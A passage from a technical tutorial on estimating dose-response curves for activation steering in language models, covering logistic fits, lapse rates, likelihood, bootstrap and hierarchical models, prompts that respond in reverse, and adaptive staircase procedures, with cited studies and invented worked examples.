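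In another case the judge caused the irregularity. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the rate rose early, dipped and then rose again. The early outputs contained words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil. A new judge prompt with examples of sad or gloomy text that should not count removed most of the early bump. When a curve is irregular, it makes sense to read the outputs before looking for a more complicated function.

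### Steering as a change in prior belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) derives the S shape from Bayesian statistics. It treats the model's answer as a choice between two hypotheses, that a concept applies or that it doesn't. The log-odds of a hypothesis equal its log-odds before any evidence plus a term for the evidence. In this account, examples in the prompt supply evidence and steering changes the starting odds.

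The derivation assumes that an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions, and that the log-odds of a concept are a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, w·h + c. Replacing h with h + αv adds α(w·v). Each unit of steering strength therefore adds the same amount, a = w·v, to the log-odds, whatever the prompt. With N examples in the prompt, the log-odds are

ℓ = b + aα + gN^(1−κ)

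Here b is the log-odds without steering or examples, and g and κ are constants fitted to the data. The exponent is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before.

Converting log-odds to a probability gives P = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)), which is the logistic function with steepness s = a and midpoint

m = −(b + gN^(1−κ)) / a

Examples in the prompt therefore move the threshold without changing the curve's steepness. With the invented values b = −4, a = 2, g = 0.5 and κ = 0.5, the midpoint is 2 with no examples, 1 with 16 examples and 0 with 64. The curve runs from 0 to 1, so the baseline rate is its height at α = 0.

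The log-odds rise linearly with α, so this account supports a logistic function on a linear dose scale, not a logarithmic one. Switching from α to the normalised dose changes only the units of m and s.

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of questions about personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each question presents a statement and asks whether the model would say it. "Yes" matches the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half. They combined 33 steering strengths with 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, and used 100 random prompts for each combination. They read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from Llama-3.1-8B.

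For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicts the crossover point, the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes more likely than not at a given strength. These predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed crossovers, and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama were similar (0.98). The correlation for probabilities was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model already tends to show. Steering had no clear effect in one model, phi-4-mini.

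These correlations are a lenient test of the formula. Predictions that were all ten percentage points too high would still correlate perfectly with the data. Between −1 and 1 the strengths are only 0.1 apart, so most held-out points there are close to points used in the fit. The formula describes averages over many prompts, and single prompts may behave differently.

Bigelow and colleagues also restrict the formula to strengths where the response keeps moving in one direction, from −3 to 3 for some personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for others. This choice of range guarantees that the curve never falls. At larger strengths, the rate of persona-matching answers moved to 50%, even with long prompts full of examples. This agrees with the limit Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved. A model whose answer no longer depends on the question will match the persona on half the questions, because "Yes" is the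 matching answer to half of them.

### Preference, utility and the plateau

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, set out to describe the whole curve, including the part where the model breaks down. For each question they take two ready-made answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite, and compute the probability P₊ or P₋ that the steered model gives to each. They derive two quantities from these:

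preference log-odds = ln(P₊ / P₋)

utility log-odds = ln[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

As an invented example, suppose that P₊ is 0.06 and P₋ is 0.02 without steering. The preference log-odds are 1.10 and the utility log-odds are −2.44. If strong steering changes the probabilities to 0.003 and 0.0001, the preference log-odds rise to 3.40 and the utility log-odds fall to −5.77. The concept's answer is now 30 times as likely as the other answer, but the model would hardly ever write either. Utility in this sense is a narrow measure, because any probability on a good third answer lowers it.

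In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the preference log-odds rose in a nearly straight line at small steering strengths, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions, although weak steering sometimes raised it.

Xu and colleagues explain the bend by the activations that a model meets in training. These occupy a limited region of activation space, and the later layers handle them reliably. Steering pushes activations out of the region. A factor called validity decay represents the damage:

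D(α) = [1 + (α − α₀)² / L]^(−ρ)

D equals 1 at α₀, where the steered activation is closest to the familiar region, and falls towards 0 on either side. L sets how far steering can go before the decline becomes serious, and ρ sets how fast the decline is. Positive and negative strengths have their own values of all three. The full formula for preference is

preference log-odds = (kα + β) D(α) + c

and the formula for utility leaves out the kα term. As long as D is close to 1, preference is a straight line with slope k, as in the Bayesian account. At very large strengths the product αD(α) behaves like α^(1−2ρ). The log-odds therefore level off if ρ is exactly 0.5, rise to a peak and return towards c if ρ is larger, and keep growing slowly if it is smaller.

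The formula is flexible enough to fit many curves, with nine parameters when it covers both signs of α, so a close fit is only weak evidence for the explanation behind it. The table shows how well it fitted preference when difference-of-means vectors were used for steering. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and a negative R² means the curve predicted the data worse than a flat line at the average.

| Model and data | Fitted to training questions | Refitted to test questions | Training curve applied to test questions |
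|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, psychopathy | 0.97 | 0.89 | −0.14 |
| Gemma, power-seeking | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, AxBench concepts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, psychopathy | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Qwen, power-seeking | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Qwen, AxBench concepts | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The shape carries over to new questions much better than the parameter values do. Part of the loss on AxBench may be noise, because each concept had only eight test items. On psychopathy, the same kind of vector raised accuracy from 50% to only 53% in Gemma and 55% in Qwen. A smooth, well-fitted preference curve can therefore come from a vector that hardly changes which answer the model gives.

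### Where the three accounts conflict

| Account | What the curve measures | Log-odds as strength rises | At extreme strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taimeskhanov and colleagues, simplified model | total probability of the concept's tokens | always rise, may curve | concept approaches 100% |
| Taimeskhanov and colleagues, transformer limit | next-token probabilities | not specified | fixed values that ignore the prompt |
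| Bigelow and colleagues | probability of the matching answer | straight line | 100% in the formula, 50% in the data |
| Xu and colleagues | one prepared answer against another | straight, then bending | plateau, fall or slow growth |

All three accounts allow a roughly logistic curve at moderate strengths, but they differ in how the log-odds bend. The log-odds can bend upwards in the simplified model, as in the "glad" and "ecstatic" example, whereas validity decay bends them downwards. Where the two differ for strong steering, the measured curves of Xu and colleagues are the better guide, because the simplified model leaves out the later layers and the rescaling step.

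They also differ over how the prompt affects the curve. In the Bayesian account, a new prompt shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape. In the simplified model, ν depends on the context, so the shape can change too. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) provides some evidence by comparing curves for the same vectors in ordinary chat and in an agent setting, where the model works through a task with tools. In all five cases, a sideways shift described the difference better than a vertical rescaling. But in three of them, the shift at the 75% response level differed from the shift at 25%, so the curves were not exact shifted copies. In these comparisons, the new context mainly moved the threshold, but it would be a mistake to assume that the slope stayed the same.

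### Curves that come back down

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found that expression of a trait usually rises and then falls as steering gets stronger. The study steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance. Trait scores peaked at low to moderate coefficients, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A minority of traits, mostly formatting and style, kept benefiting from stronger steering.

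The difference in judges may explain much of the contrast with the plateaus that Taimeskhanov and colleagues reported. A judge that accepts any related word will accept a string of broken sentences about evil. GPT-4.1 used a separate scoring guide for each trait, and garbled text is likely to score poorly on those guides. This remains a guess because nobody has run both judges on the same outputs.

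Some outcomes must rise and then fall as steering gets stronger. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* measures how often a steered Llama-3.3-70B drifts off topic and then restarts its answer. This can't happen when steering is too weak to cause drift, or when it is so strong that the model can't correct itself. The share of responses with a second attempt peaked at 2.7%, at a strength slightly below the steering threshold. With about 226 responses at each strength, that is only six responses, so the position of the peak is uncertain.

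Removing bad outputs can hide a fall in the curve. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, omits from its published curves the Qwen conditions that degraded at coefficients of ±500. Pinto drops individual incoherent outputs, so the outcome becomes the rate among coherent outputs. At one dose, this left 8 usable pairs out of 200. Either choice is defensible if the report gives the number of outputs removed at each dose.

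### Choosing a function

The choice of curve should start from a plot of the behaviour's rate and the share of garbled outputs at every dose, over a range that extends past the peak. If the rate rises and then levels off, the logistic function with a baseline and a lapse rate is the natural first choice. As a simple check, a plot of the log-odds of the rate against the dose should be roughly straight in the middle, although the ends will bend if the baseline or lapse rate is above zero.

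If the rate falls after its peak, the logistic function should be fitted only to the doses up to the peak. In one case in Pinto, the response of OLMo-2-7B in the agent setting reached 0.995 at dose 30 and collapsed to about zero at dose 43. The fit included the collapse, so the curve sloped downwards, with its midpoint at 37.1, in the middle of the collapse. By that fit, the agent setting raised the midpoint by 20.4, but the dose at which the measured responses crossed 50% was actually 3.6 lower in the agent setting. Pinto excluded the case from the main results.

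The highest observed rate may not be the true peak. In an invented example, three neighbouring doses give rates of 94%, 96% and 95% with 100 trials each. These differences are well within sampling error, so all three doses belong to the plateau. It is safer to fix a rule in advance, such as cutting the curve at the first dose where the rate is clearly below the plateau or where garbled outputs exceed a stated share of the total.

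Other S-shaped functions are also worth trying. Pinto fitted five, including the logistic, to each of five cases and compared them by AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The logistic had the best score in only one case. The estimated difference between the chat and agent midpoints varied by up to a factor of three depending on the function, but its direction was the same in all 25 fits. If the threshold changes noticeably from one reasonable function to another, the reported uncertainty should include that variation.

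A rise-and-fall model is needed when the decline itself matters, for example to find the dose with the highest rate. A simple version multiplies the onset of the behaviour by the survival of usable text:

P(α) = F(α; m₁, s₁) × [1 − F(α; m₂, s₂)]

With the invented values m₁ = 2, s₁ = 3, m₂ = 5 and s₂ = 2, the rate is about 50% at strength 2, 94% at 3, 88% at 4, 50% at 5 and 12% at 6. The curve crosses 50% twice, and the threshold is the lower crossing. This version assumes a baseline of zero and treats onset and breakdown as independent. For log-odds read directly from the model, the formula of Xu and colleagues also describes a rise and fall, with six parameters for positive strengths alone. Fitting either formula requires measurements at several strengths on each side of the peak.

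Sometimes neither model fits the data. If the experimenter has good reason to think that the rate never falls over the range tested, they can require only that the curve never falls. The simplest method averages neighbouring rates that are in the wrong order. For example, made-up rates of 10%, 30%, 26% and 60%, each from the same number of trials, become 10%, 28%, 28% and 60%. *A goodness-of-fit test for parametric and semi-parametric models in multiresponse regression* (2010) describes a method that gives a smoother result by converting an unrestricted smooth curve into one that only rises.

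Local fitting is better when the curve might fall. *Human Echolocation in Static Situations* (2018), a study of how people detect objects from echoes, uses a method by Zychaluk and Foster that fits a line around each stimulus level instead of one formula to the whole curve. With a local fit, the experimenter can still read off the threshold but has to estimate the slope from nearby points, which takes more doses around the threshold. Neither method corrects a faulty outcome measure. The dip in the curve for evil came from the judge, and smoothing it away would have left the false positives in the data.

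## Estimating threshold and slope from a fixed set of doses

If a plot of the rates suggests an S-shaped curve, the experimenter can measure it with a fixed grid of doses, a procedure psychophysicists call the method of constant stimuli. Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* that an adaptive procedure can find a single threshold with fewer trials. A fixed grid, however, covers the whole curve, including both plateaus.

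### Placing the doses

A short pilot run, with perhaps ten outputs at each of a few widely spaced doses, shows roughly where the behaviour starts and where it levels off. The pilot should go past the peak so that the main grid can stop before any decline.

Putting most of the main trials near the threshold is inefficient, as Wichmann and Hill (2001) show in *The psychometric function II*. They simulated an observer in a two-option task and compared seven ways of placing six stimulus levels. Two of the seven had no level at which the observer was right at least 95% of the time. With 120 trials in total, those two placements gave intervals for the midpoint more than three times as wide as the best placement did. They also needed nearly 960 trials to estimate the slope as precisely as three other placements did with about 200. Moving a single level from the 75% point to the 95% point improved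 every estimate.

A count of yes answers varies most when the true rate is 50% and very little when the rate is close to 0% or 100%, so levels near the plateaus constrain the fitted curve more than levels in the middle. This advantage is smaller for a steered model with a low upper plateau. If that plateau is 75%, the variance of a single yes/no outcome is 0.19, not far below the maximum of 0.25, so the upper plateau needs more trials.

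A reasonable minimum is six doses: zero, another dose near the lower plateau, one on each side of the threshold, and two near the upper plateau. Wichmann and Hill found that 120 trials in total were too few to estimate thresholds and slopes reliably for some placements of the stimulus levels.

The experimenter should run every prompt at every dose if the budget allows, and otherwise assign prompts to doses at random so that no dose gets systematically easier prompts. The judge should receive the outputs in shuffled order, without their doses.

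### The binomial likelihood

Suppose that kᵢ of the nᵢ outputs at dose xᵢ show the behaviour. If the trials are independent, the probability of getting exactly these counts from a curve Ψ is

L = Π C(nᵢ, kᵢ) Ψ(xᵢ)^kᵢ [1 − Ψ(xᵢ)]^(nᵢ − kᵢ)

where Π multiplies over the doses and C(nᵢ, kᵢ) is the number of orders in which the kᵢ positives could have occurred. L is called the likelihood when the counts are fixed and the parameters m, s, γ and λ vary. Maximum-likelihood fitting searches for the parameters that make L as large as possible. Software works with the logarithm, which has the same maximum:

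ln L = constant + Σ { kᵢ ln Ψ(xᵢ) + (nᵢ − kᵢ) ln[1 − Ψ(xᵢ)] }

The following data are invented. An experimenter tests normalised doses from 0 to 0.10, running 50 trials at each dose. The last column shows the logistic curve with m = 0.05, s = 100 and γ = λ = 0.05.

| Normalised dose | Positives out of 50 | Observed rate | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6% | 5.6% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 10% | 9.3% |
| 0.04 | 15 | 30% | 29.2% |
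| 0.06 | 35 | 70% | 70.8% |
| 0.08 | 45 | 90% | 90.7% |
| 0.10 | 47 | 94% | 94.4% |

At dose 0.06, 35 positives are about 60 times as probable under this curve as under one that predicts 50%. The maximum-likelihood estimates are m = 0.050, s ≈ 96, and γ ≈ λ ≈ 0.053, which are very close to the values in the table.

### How precise the estimates are

A rough calculation shows how well 50 trials at the midpoint would locate the threshold. At a true rate of 50%, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 0.071. The slope of the curve there is (1 − γ − λ)s/4 = 22.5 per unit of dose. Dividing the first number by the second turns the error in the rate into an error in the dose:

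0.071 / 22.5 ≈ 0.003

The threshold is 0.050 ± 0.003 (one standard error), with a 95% interval of about 0.044 to 0.056. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so reducing it to 0.001 would take about 500 trials at the midpoint.

This calculation treats the slope and the plateaus as known, but the fit has to estimate them too. When it does, the standard large-sample formula still gives a threshold error of about 0.003 for all 300 trials together. The steepness s is much less certain. Its standard error is about 24, so the data are compatible with values from about half to one and a half times the estimate. Comparing the slopes of two vectors therefore takes far more trials than comparing their thresholds.

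### What goes wrong when lapses are fixed at zero

Many psychophysicists used to fix λ at zero, which forces the curve to rise to 100%. A single missed trial can then distort the fit, as in the earlier example where one halved the fitted slope. This follows from the likelihood formula. If the curve predicts 99.9% at the highest dose, a single negative output there lowers ln L by 6.9, as much as ten outputs at a dose where the curve predicts 50%. The fit can avoid this penalty only by predicting a lower rate at the highest dose, and with the ceiling fixed at 100%, that requires making the whole curve shallower.

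Wichmann and Hill (2001) tested how the treatment of the fitted lapse rate, λ, affects threshold and slope estimates in 672,000 simulated experiments with true lapse rates from 0 to 5%. With λ fixed at zero, the fits underestimated the slope by up to 30%. Thresholds were off by up to 8% of the stimulus range, compared with 4% when λ could vary between 0 and 0.06. More data narrowed the intervals without reducing the bias, so with 960 trials the 95% interval often missed the true value. Fixing λ at a small positive value worked only if that value was within about 0.01 of the true rate.

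Steered models can have much lower ceilings. Suppose λ is 0.25 and the other parameters of the invented curve stay the same, so the behaviour never appears in more than 75% of outputs. The midpoint m is still 0.050, but the rate there is now only 40%. The dose that gives a 50% rate is

0.05 + (1/100) ln(0.45 / 0.25) ≈ 0.056

Fitting the exact rates of this curve at the six doses with λ fixed at zero gives a midpoint of about 0.064 instead of 0.050, and an s of about 44 instead of 100. Both estimates are badly wrong even though the data contain no noise. Capping λ at the usual 0.06 would distort the fit in the same direction.

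The lapse rate λ needs a wide range in steering experiments, perhaps 0 to 0.5, but letting it vary works only if the grid of doses reaches the upper plateau. The documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for psychophysics, warns that a free lapse rate causes problems when few or no trials lie near the plateau, because the data then contain almost no information about λ. Fixing λ is no safer. *Fitting the psychometric function* (Treutwein and Strasburger, 1999) notes that fixing parameters other than the threshold at wrong values can bias the threshold by an unknown amount.

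In steering experiments, λ is worth reporting because a value of 0.25 means that the vector fails on a quarter of outputs even at its best dose. Wichmann and Hill estimate λ only to avoid biasing their estimates of the threshold and slope.

The 50% point is the dose at which half of all outputs show the behaviour, here 0.056. The midpoint is the dose at the middle of the transition, whatever the height of the plateaus, and it is statistically safer. When Wichmann and Hill fitted four S-shaped functions to the same simulated data, the number and placement of trials explained 98.6% of the variation in the width of the midpoint's interval. For the point where F is 0.2, number and placement explained only 84.4%, and the choice of function could change the interval by nearly a factor of two. Reporting both doses with their definitions has no drawback.

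### Checking the fit

A fitting program returns parameters for any data, including data that the curve describes badly. The usual measure of misfit is the deviance,

D = 2 Σ { kᵢ ln[kᵢ / (nᵢΨᵢ)] + (nᵢ − kᵢ) ln[(nᵢ − kᵢ) / (nᵢ(1 − Ψᵢ))] }

where Ψᵢ is the fitted rate at dose xᵢ. D is zero if the curve passes through every observed rate, and it grows as the points move away from the curve.

To decide whether D is too large, Wichmann and Hill simulate at least 10,000 data sets from the fitted curve and compute each one's deviance. If the real deviance is higher than 97.5% of the simulated ones, the curve fits the data poorly. They prefer this to the standard chi-squared tables, which assume large samples. In one of their examples, with 50 trials at each of six levels, the chi-squared test failed to reject 60% of the data sets that the simulation test rejected.

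A fitted curve can have the wrong shape even when its deviance is normal. In one of Wichmann's vision experiments, with 50 trials at each of ten levels, the deviance was normal, but the residuals (the signed distances of the points from the curve) had a correlation of −0.61 with the predicted rates. This would hardly ever happen if the curve were right. For steering, a plot of the residuals against dose would show whether the response has started to fall at the highest doses.

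A deviance close to zero is also suspicious. The counts above lie almost exactly on the fitted curve because they were invented to do so. Wichmann and Hill suspect that when real data fit this well, the experimenter has often removed outliers informally.

### Intervals by bootstrap or Bayesian fit

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating the experiment in simulation. In the parametric version, which Wichmann and Hill recommend, the experimenter draws new counts at each dose from the fitted curve, refits all four parameters, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the simulated thresholds gives a simple interval for the threshold, and the middle 95% of the simulated slopes gives one for the slope.

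The bootstrap simulates data from the estimated curve, which may not be the true one. Wichmann and Hill therefore repeat the bootstrap from eight nearby pairs of parameter values and keep the widest of the nine intervals, including the original.

A Bayesian fit multiplies the likelihood by a prior, which is the plausibility assigned to each parameter value before the experiment. The result is a probability distribution over the parameters, and a 95% interval contains 95% of that probability. Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann (2005), in *Bayesian inference for psychometric functions*, compared this approach with maximum likelihood plus bootstrap and found the Bayesian intervals better. The University of Tübingen's free program *Psignifit* does the calculation in MATLAB or Python.

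*Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* (Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues, 2016) describes the program's default priors, which are meant for experienced human observers. The prior for the lapse rate peaks at zero and puts only about 6% probability on values above 0.25, so a flatter prior is better for a steered model with a low ceiling. The program reports the width of the curve instead of s. The width is the distance between the doses where F is 0.05 and 0.95. For the logistic function, it is 5.89/s, or about 0.059 in the invented example.

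### Averaging over prompts that differ

The calculations so far treat all outputs at one dose as draws from a single rate. But the rate usually differs between prompts, and the curve averaged over prompts can have a shape that no individual prompt's curve has.

As an extreme example, suppose half the prompts have a threshold of 0.03 and the other half a threshold of 0.07. Both groups have s = 200 and no baseline or lapses, so each curve has a peak slope of 200/4 = 50 per unit of dose. At a dose of 0.05, the first group shows the behaviour in 98% of outputs and the second in 2%. Both curves are nearly flat there, so the average of the two curves has a slope of about 3.5.

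| Normalised dose | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 50% | 0.03% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| 0.07 | 99.97% | 50% | 75% |

The average crosses 50% at a dose of 0.05, where almost no individual prompt is near 50%. A single logistic curve through the 25% and 75% points would have a peak slope of about 14, which is less than a third of either group's slope and four times the slope of the average at its midpoint. The vector acts abruptly at a dose that depends on the prompt, but an experimenter might conclude from this fit that it acts gradually.

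If the thresholds spread out smoothly, the average keeps its S shape but becomes shallower. For normally distributed thresholds with a standard deviation of σ, a common approximation for the steepness of the average curve is

s_average ≈ s / √[1 + (sσ/1.7)²]

With s = 200 and σ = 0.02, for example, the average curve has a steepness of about 78.

Pooled counts can't always show whether prompts differ in their response rates. If 50 randomly chosen prompts are each run once at a dose, the count of positives has the same distribution whether every prompt has a rate of 50% or half have a rate of 100% and half a rate of 0%. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter must run each prompt several times at each dose, or read the probabilities directly when the answer is a single token.

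### Overdispersion

Repeated runs of the same prompt are not independent evidence about prompts in general, so the counts vary more from one set of prompts to another than the binomial formula predicts. Statisticians call this overdispersion.

The beta-binomial model of Schütt and colleagues adds one parameter for this, η, which runs from 0 to 1. Each block of trials gets its own success probability, drawn from a distribution with mean Ψ(x) and variance η²Ψ(x)[1 − Ψ(x)]. In a block of N trials, the variance of the observed rate is larger than the binomial variance by a factor of

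1 + (N − 1)η²

For steering, the natural block is the set of outputs from one prompt at one dose. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used 384 completions at each strength, 32 for each of 12 prompts. The table shows how many independent trials those 384 completions would be equivalent to for some invented values of η, if the aim is to describe prompts in general.

| η | Variance factor | Equivalent independent trials |
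|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 384 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 171 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 44 |
| 0.96 | about 30 | 13 |

The two invented groups produce the last value at a dose of 0.05, where almost all the outputs from a given prompt agree, so 32 completions give little more information than one. Extra completions per prompt make the estimate for that prompt more precise, but only extra prompts substantially improve the estimate for the population.

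Schütt and colleagues simulated observers with η = 0.2 and found that the 95% intervals from their beta-binomial model contained the true value in 92% to 97% of experiments. A plain binomial fit did worse, and became less reliable with more trials. At η = 0.5, the beta-binomial intervals for the threshold contained the true value only about 80% of the time when the trials came in five or ten blocks, one at each stimulus level. This happened because the default prior assigns a probability of only one in a thousand to values of η that high. That prior suits human observers, since none of 489 real data sets from experiments on visual contrast had an η above 0.35. In steering experiments, η can easily exceed 0.35, so they need a flatter prior.

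The model also assumes that the success probability is drawn independently for each block. But a prompt that responds easily at one dose will probably respond easily at the next, so the errors at different doses are correlated. Schütt and colleagues advise against pooling data when some items, such as photographs in a vision experiment, are harder than others.

### Resampling by prompt

A bootstrap over prompts handles this more directly. If there are 60 prompts, the experimenter draws 60 from the list with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw includes all of that prompt's outputs at every dose. The experimenter then refits the average curve and repeats the process a few thousand times.

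This departs from the advice of Wichmann and Hill, who prefer simulating from the fitted curve because they regard the observed rates as noisy samples from it. Their argument assumes independent binomial trials. Drawing every output independently from the average curve leaves out the differences between prompts, so the intervals will usually be too narrow if prompts repeat.

Resampling only twelve prompts tends to give intervals that are too narrow, because so few prompts represent the population poorly. If the result is only about those twelve prompts, the experimenter can keep the list fixed and resample the outputs within each prompt. A claim about how the model responds to new prompts has to include the variation between prompts.

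### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model gives each prompt its own curve and also describes how the curves vary. In a simple version, prompt j has the threshold

mⱼ = m + uⱼ

where m is the average threshold and the deviations uⱼ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Fitting the model gives the slope of a typical prompt, the average threshold and the spread σ. Prompts with little data borrow information from the rest, since the model pulls their estimates towards the average. The same approach can let the slope and the plateaus vary.

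*Pain-free Bayesian inference of psychometric functions* (Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues, 2014) used a normal population model of this kind to separate differences between subjects from measurement noise. In a steering experiment, prompts take the place of subjects.

The assumed population distribution can be wrong. For the two invented groups, a normal model would give an average threshold of 0.05, which no prompt has. A histogram of the estimated thresholds would show the two clusters. The simple version also assumes that every prompt's curve rises, but steering often has the opposite effect on some prompts.

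### Prompts that respond in the wrong direction

Tan, Chanin and colleagues call a prompt anti-steerable if steering has the opposite of the intended effect on it (*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, 2024). In many of their data sets, almost half the prompts were anti-steerable. They suspect the vectors for these data sets capture irrelevant features of the questions as well as the behaviour, even though they had balanced the answer options in the training examples.

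Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, with 500 evaluation questions for each. They compared the log-odds of the two possible answers with and without steering. On average, steering moved the log-odds toward the intended answer, but on about a third of the questions it moved them away. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, and was lower where the activation differences of the individual training pairs pointed in similar directions.

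These figures count every decrease, however small, and most of the experiments used a single multiplier of 1. A vector with no consistent effect would produce a share of 50%. If the effects on individual prompts follow a normal distribution and a third of them are negative, the standard deviation of the effect is about 2.3 times its average. Even a fairly large average effect can therefore be a poor predictor of the effect on the next prompt.

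Some reversals may depend on how strongly the prompt produces the behaviour before steering. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that difference-of-means vectors often did harm on examples that already showed the behaviour. The suggested reason is that the vector represents the change from negative to positive examples, and its construction doesn't account for applying that change to an example that is already positive. An experimenter can look for this by plotting each prompt's change in log-odds against its unsteered log-odds.

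Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, blame a small part of the vector. They looked for the directions in activation space along which the model's next-token loss curves most sharply. The component of an ordinary steering vector along these directions usually makes up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. They steered with that component alone, using three models, four tasks, three layers per model and ten strengths. The unwanted token was then more probable than the wanted one on 53% to 100% of inputs.

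These rates are for the isolated component, so they can't be compared with the one third that Braun and colleagues found for whole vectors. Azizi and colleagues' rate also compares two tokens under steering, not the steered model with the unsteered one, so a prompt that started far on the wrong side and moved part of the way towards the target would count as a failure. Removing the component improved generated text in all 25 conditions they tested, which supports the idea that it does harm. But removing it barely changed the single-token results, the kind in which Braun and colleagues counted reversals.

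A prompt that does not respond at all is a different case. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) calls about a quarter of its prompts "anti-steerable", but describes them as showing no meaningful shift until the steering was extremely strong, by which point the completions were often incoherent or off topic. Such prompts may have thresholds above the usable range of doses.

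Sometimes the whole curve runs backwards. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that some vectors in the outputs of attention heads detect a concept well but suppress it when added and bring it out when subtracted. The effect is roughly monotonic and appears in several combinations of model and concept. The experimenter can then reverse the vector's sign and fit the curve as usual. This does not help when the model responds backwards to only some prompts, because it would also reverse the responses that were in the correct direction.

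A pooled curve can hide prompts on which steering reduces the behaviour, because they are absorbed into its lapse rate. In an invented example, all prompts show the behaviour 30% of the time without steering. Strong steering raises the rate to 95% for 70% of the prompts and lowers it to 5% for the rest. The pooled rate levels off at 68%, so the fitted λ is 0.32. The vector works reliably on most prompts and has the opposite effect on the others, but this λ makes it look as if the vector fails at random on about a third of outputs.

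To find out which is happening, the experimenter has to examine each prompt separately. For single-token answers, the experimenter can compute the change in log-odds exactly at every dose. For longer outputs, sampling noise creates false reversals. If a prompt has a true rate of 20% at two doses and the experimenter samples 50 outputs at each, the higher dose will show fewer positives about 45% of the time. A prompt should count as reversed only if the interval for its change lies entirely below zero, and a hierarchical model should allow negative slopes so that the results can include these prompts.

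## Choosing each dose from earlier results

An adaptive procedure chooses each dose from the results so far, so it generates fewer outputs at uninformative doses than a fixed grid does. Whether this is worthwhile for a language model depends on how long the outputs are, how much it costs to judge them and how many steering vectors are being tested.

### Staircases

Several research groups independently invented the staircase, the simplest adaptive procedure, in the 1940s. The best-known early account is a 1948 paper by Wilfrid Dixon and Alexander Mood. In a typical use, a tester drops a weight on a sample of explosive powder and records whether the powder explodes. Even a drop that doesn't set off the powder packs it more tightly, so each sample can be tested only once. The tester drops the weight on the next sample from one step lower after an explosion and from one step higher otherwise.

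For steering, a "one-up one-down" staircase lowers the dose by one step after a positive (an output that shows the behaviour) and raises it by one step after a negative. The dose then hovers around the level where moves up and down are equally likely. If p is the rate of positives at that dose, then p = 1 − p, so p = 0.5 and the staircase finds the 50% point of the curve.

*Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) describes rules for finding points other than the 50% point. The experimenter lowers the dose only after n positives in a row at the same dose, and raises it after any negative. If p is the probability of a positive at a given dose, the probability of n in a row is pⁿ, so the staircase settles around the dose where pⁿ = 0.5.

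| The dose goes down after | Balance | Rate it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 positive | p = 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 positives in a row | p² = 0.5 | 70.7% |
| 3 positives in a row | p³ = 0.5 | 79.4% |
| 4 positives in a row | p⁴ = 0.5 | 84.1% |

The rule can be reversed to target a low rate of positives. If the dose goes up only after two negatives in a row and down after any positive, it balances where (1 − p)² = 0.5, which gives p ≈ 29.3%.

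Another way to move the target is to make the upward and downward steps different sizes. Let U be the upward step and D the downward step. At a dose where the rate is p, the average change is U(1 − p) − Dp. This is zero when

U / D = p / (1 − p)

For a target of 75%, the ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the dose goes up three units after a negative and down one unit after a positive. Lilljebjörn and colleagues used a ratio of 2 in their driving simulator, which gives a target of two thirds. The ratio is easy to get backwards. Christian Kaernbach published this weighted method in 1991, but a typing error swapped the two steps in his printed equation, as he mentions in a mailing-list message, *Re: Usual settings for the transformed up-down procedure*. With the steps swapped, an experimenter would find the 25% point instead of the 75% point.

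### A short invented run

This example uses the invented curve from the previous section, with its midpoint at a normalised dose of 0.05, s = 100 and plateaus at 5% and 95%. The curve reaches 70.7% at a dose of 0.060. The staircase below starts at 0.10, on the upper plateau, and lowers the dose after two positives in a row. The step shrinks from 0.02 to 0.01 at the second reversal (change of direction).

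| Outputs | Dose | Labels | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.10 | yes, yes | down 0.02 |
| 3–4 | 0.08 | yes, yes | down 0.02 |
| 5–6 | 0.06 | yes, no | up 0.02 (reversal) |
| 7–8 | 0.08 | yes, yes | down 0.01 (reversal) |
| 9–10 | 0.07 | yes, yes | down 0.01 |
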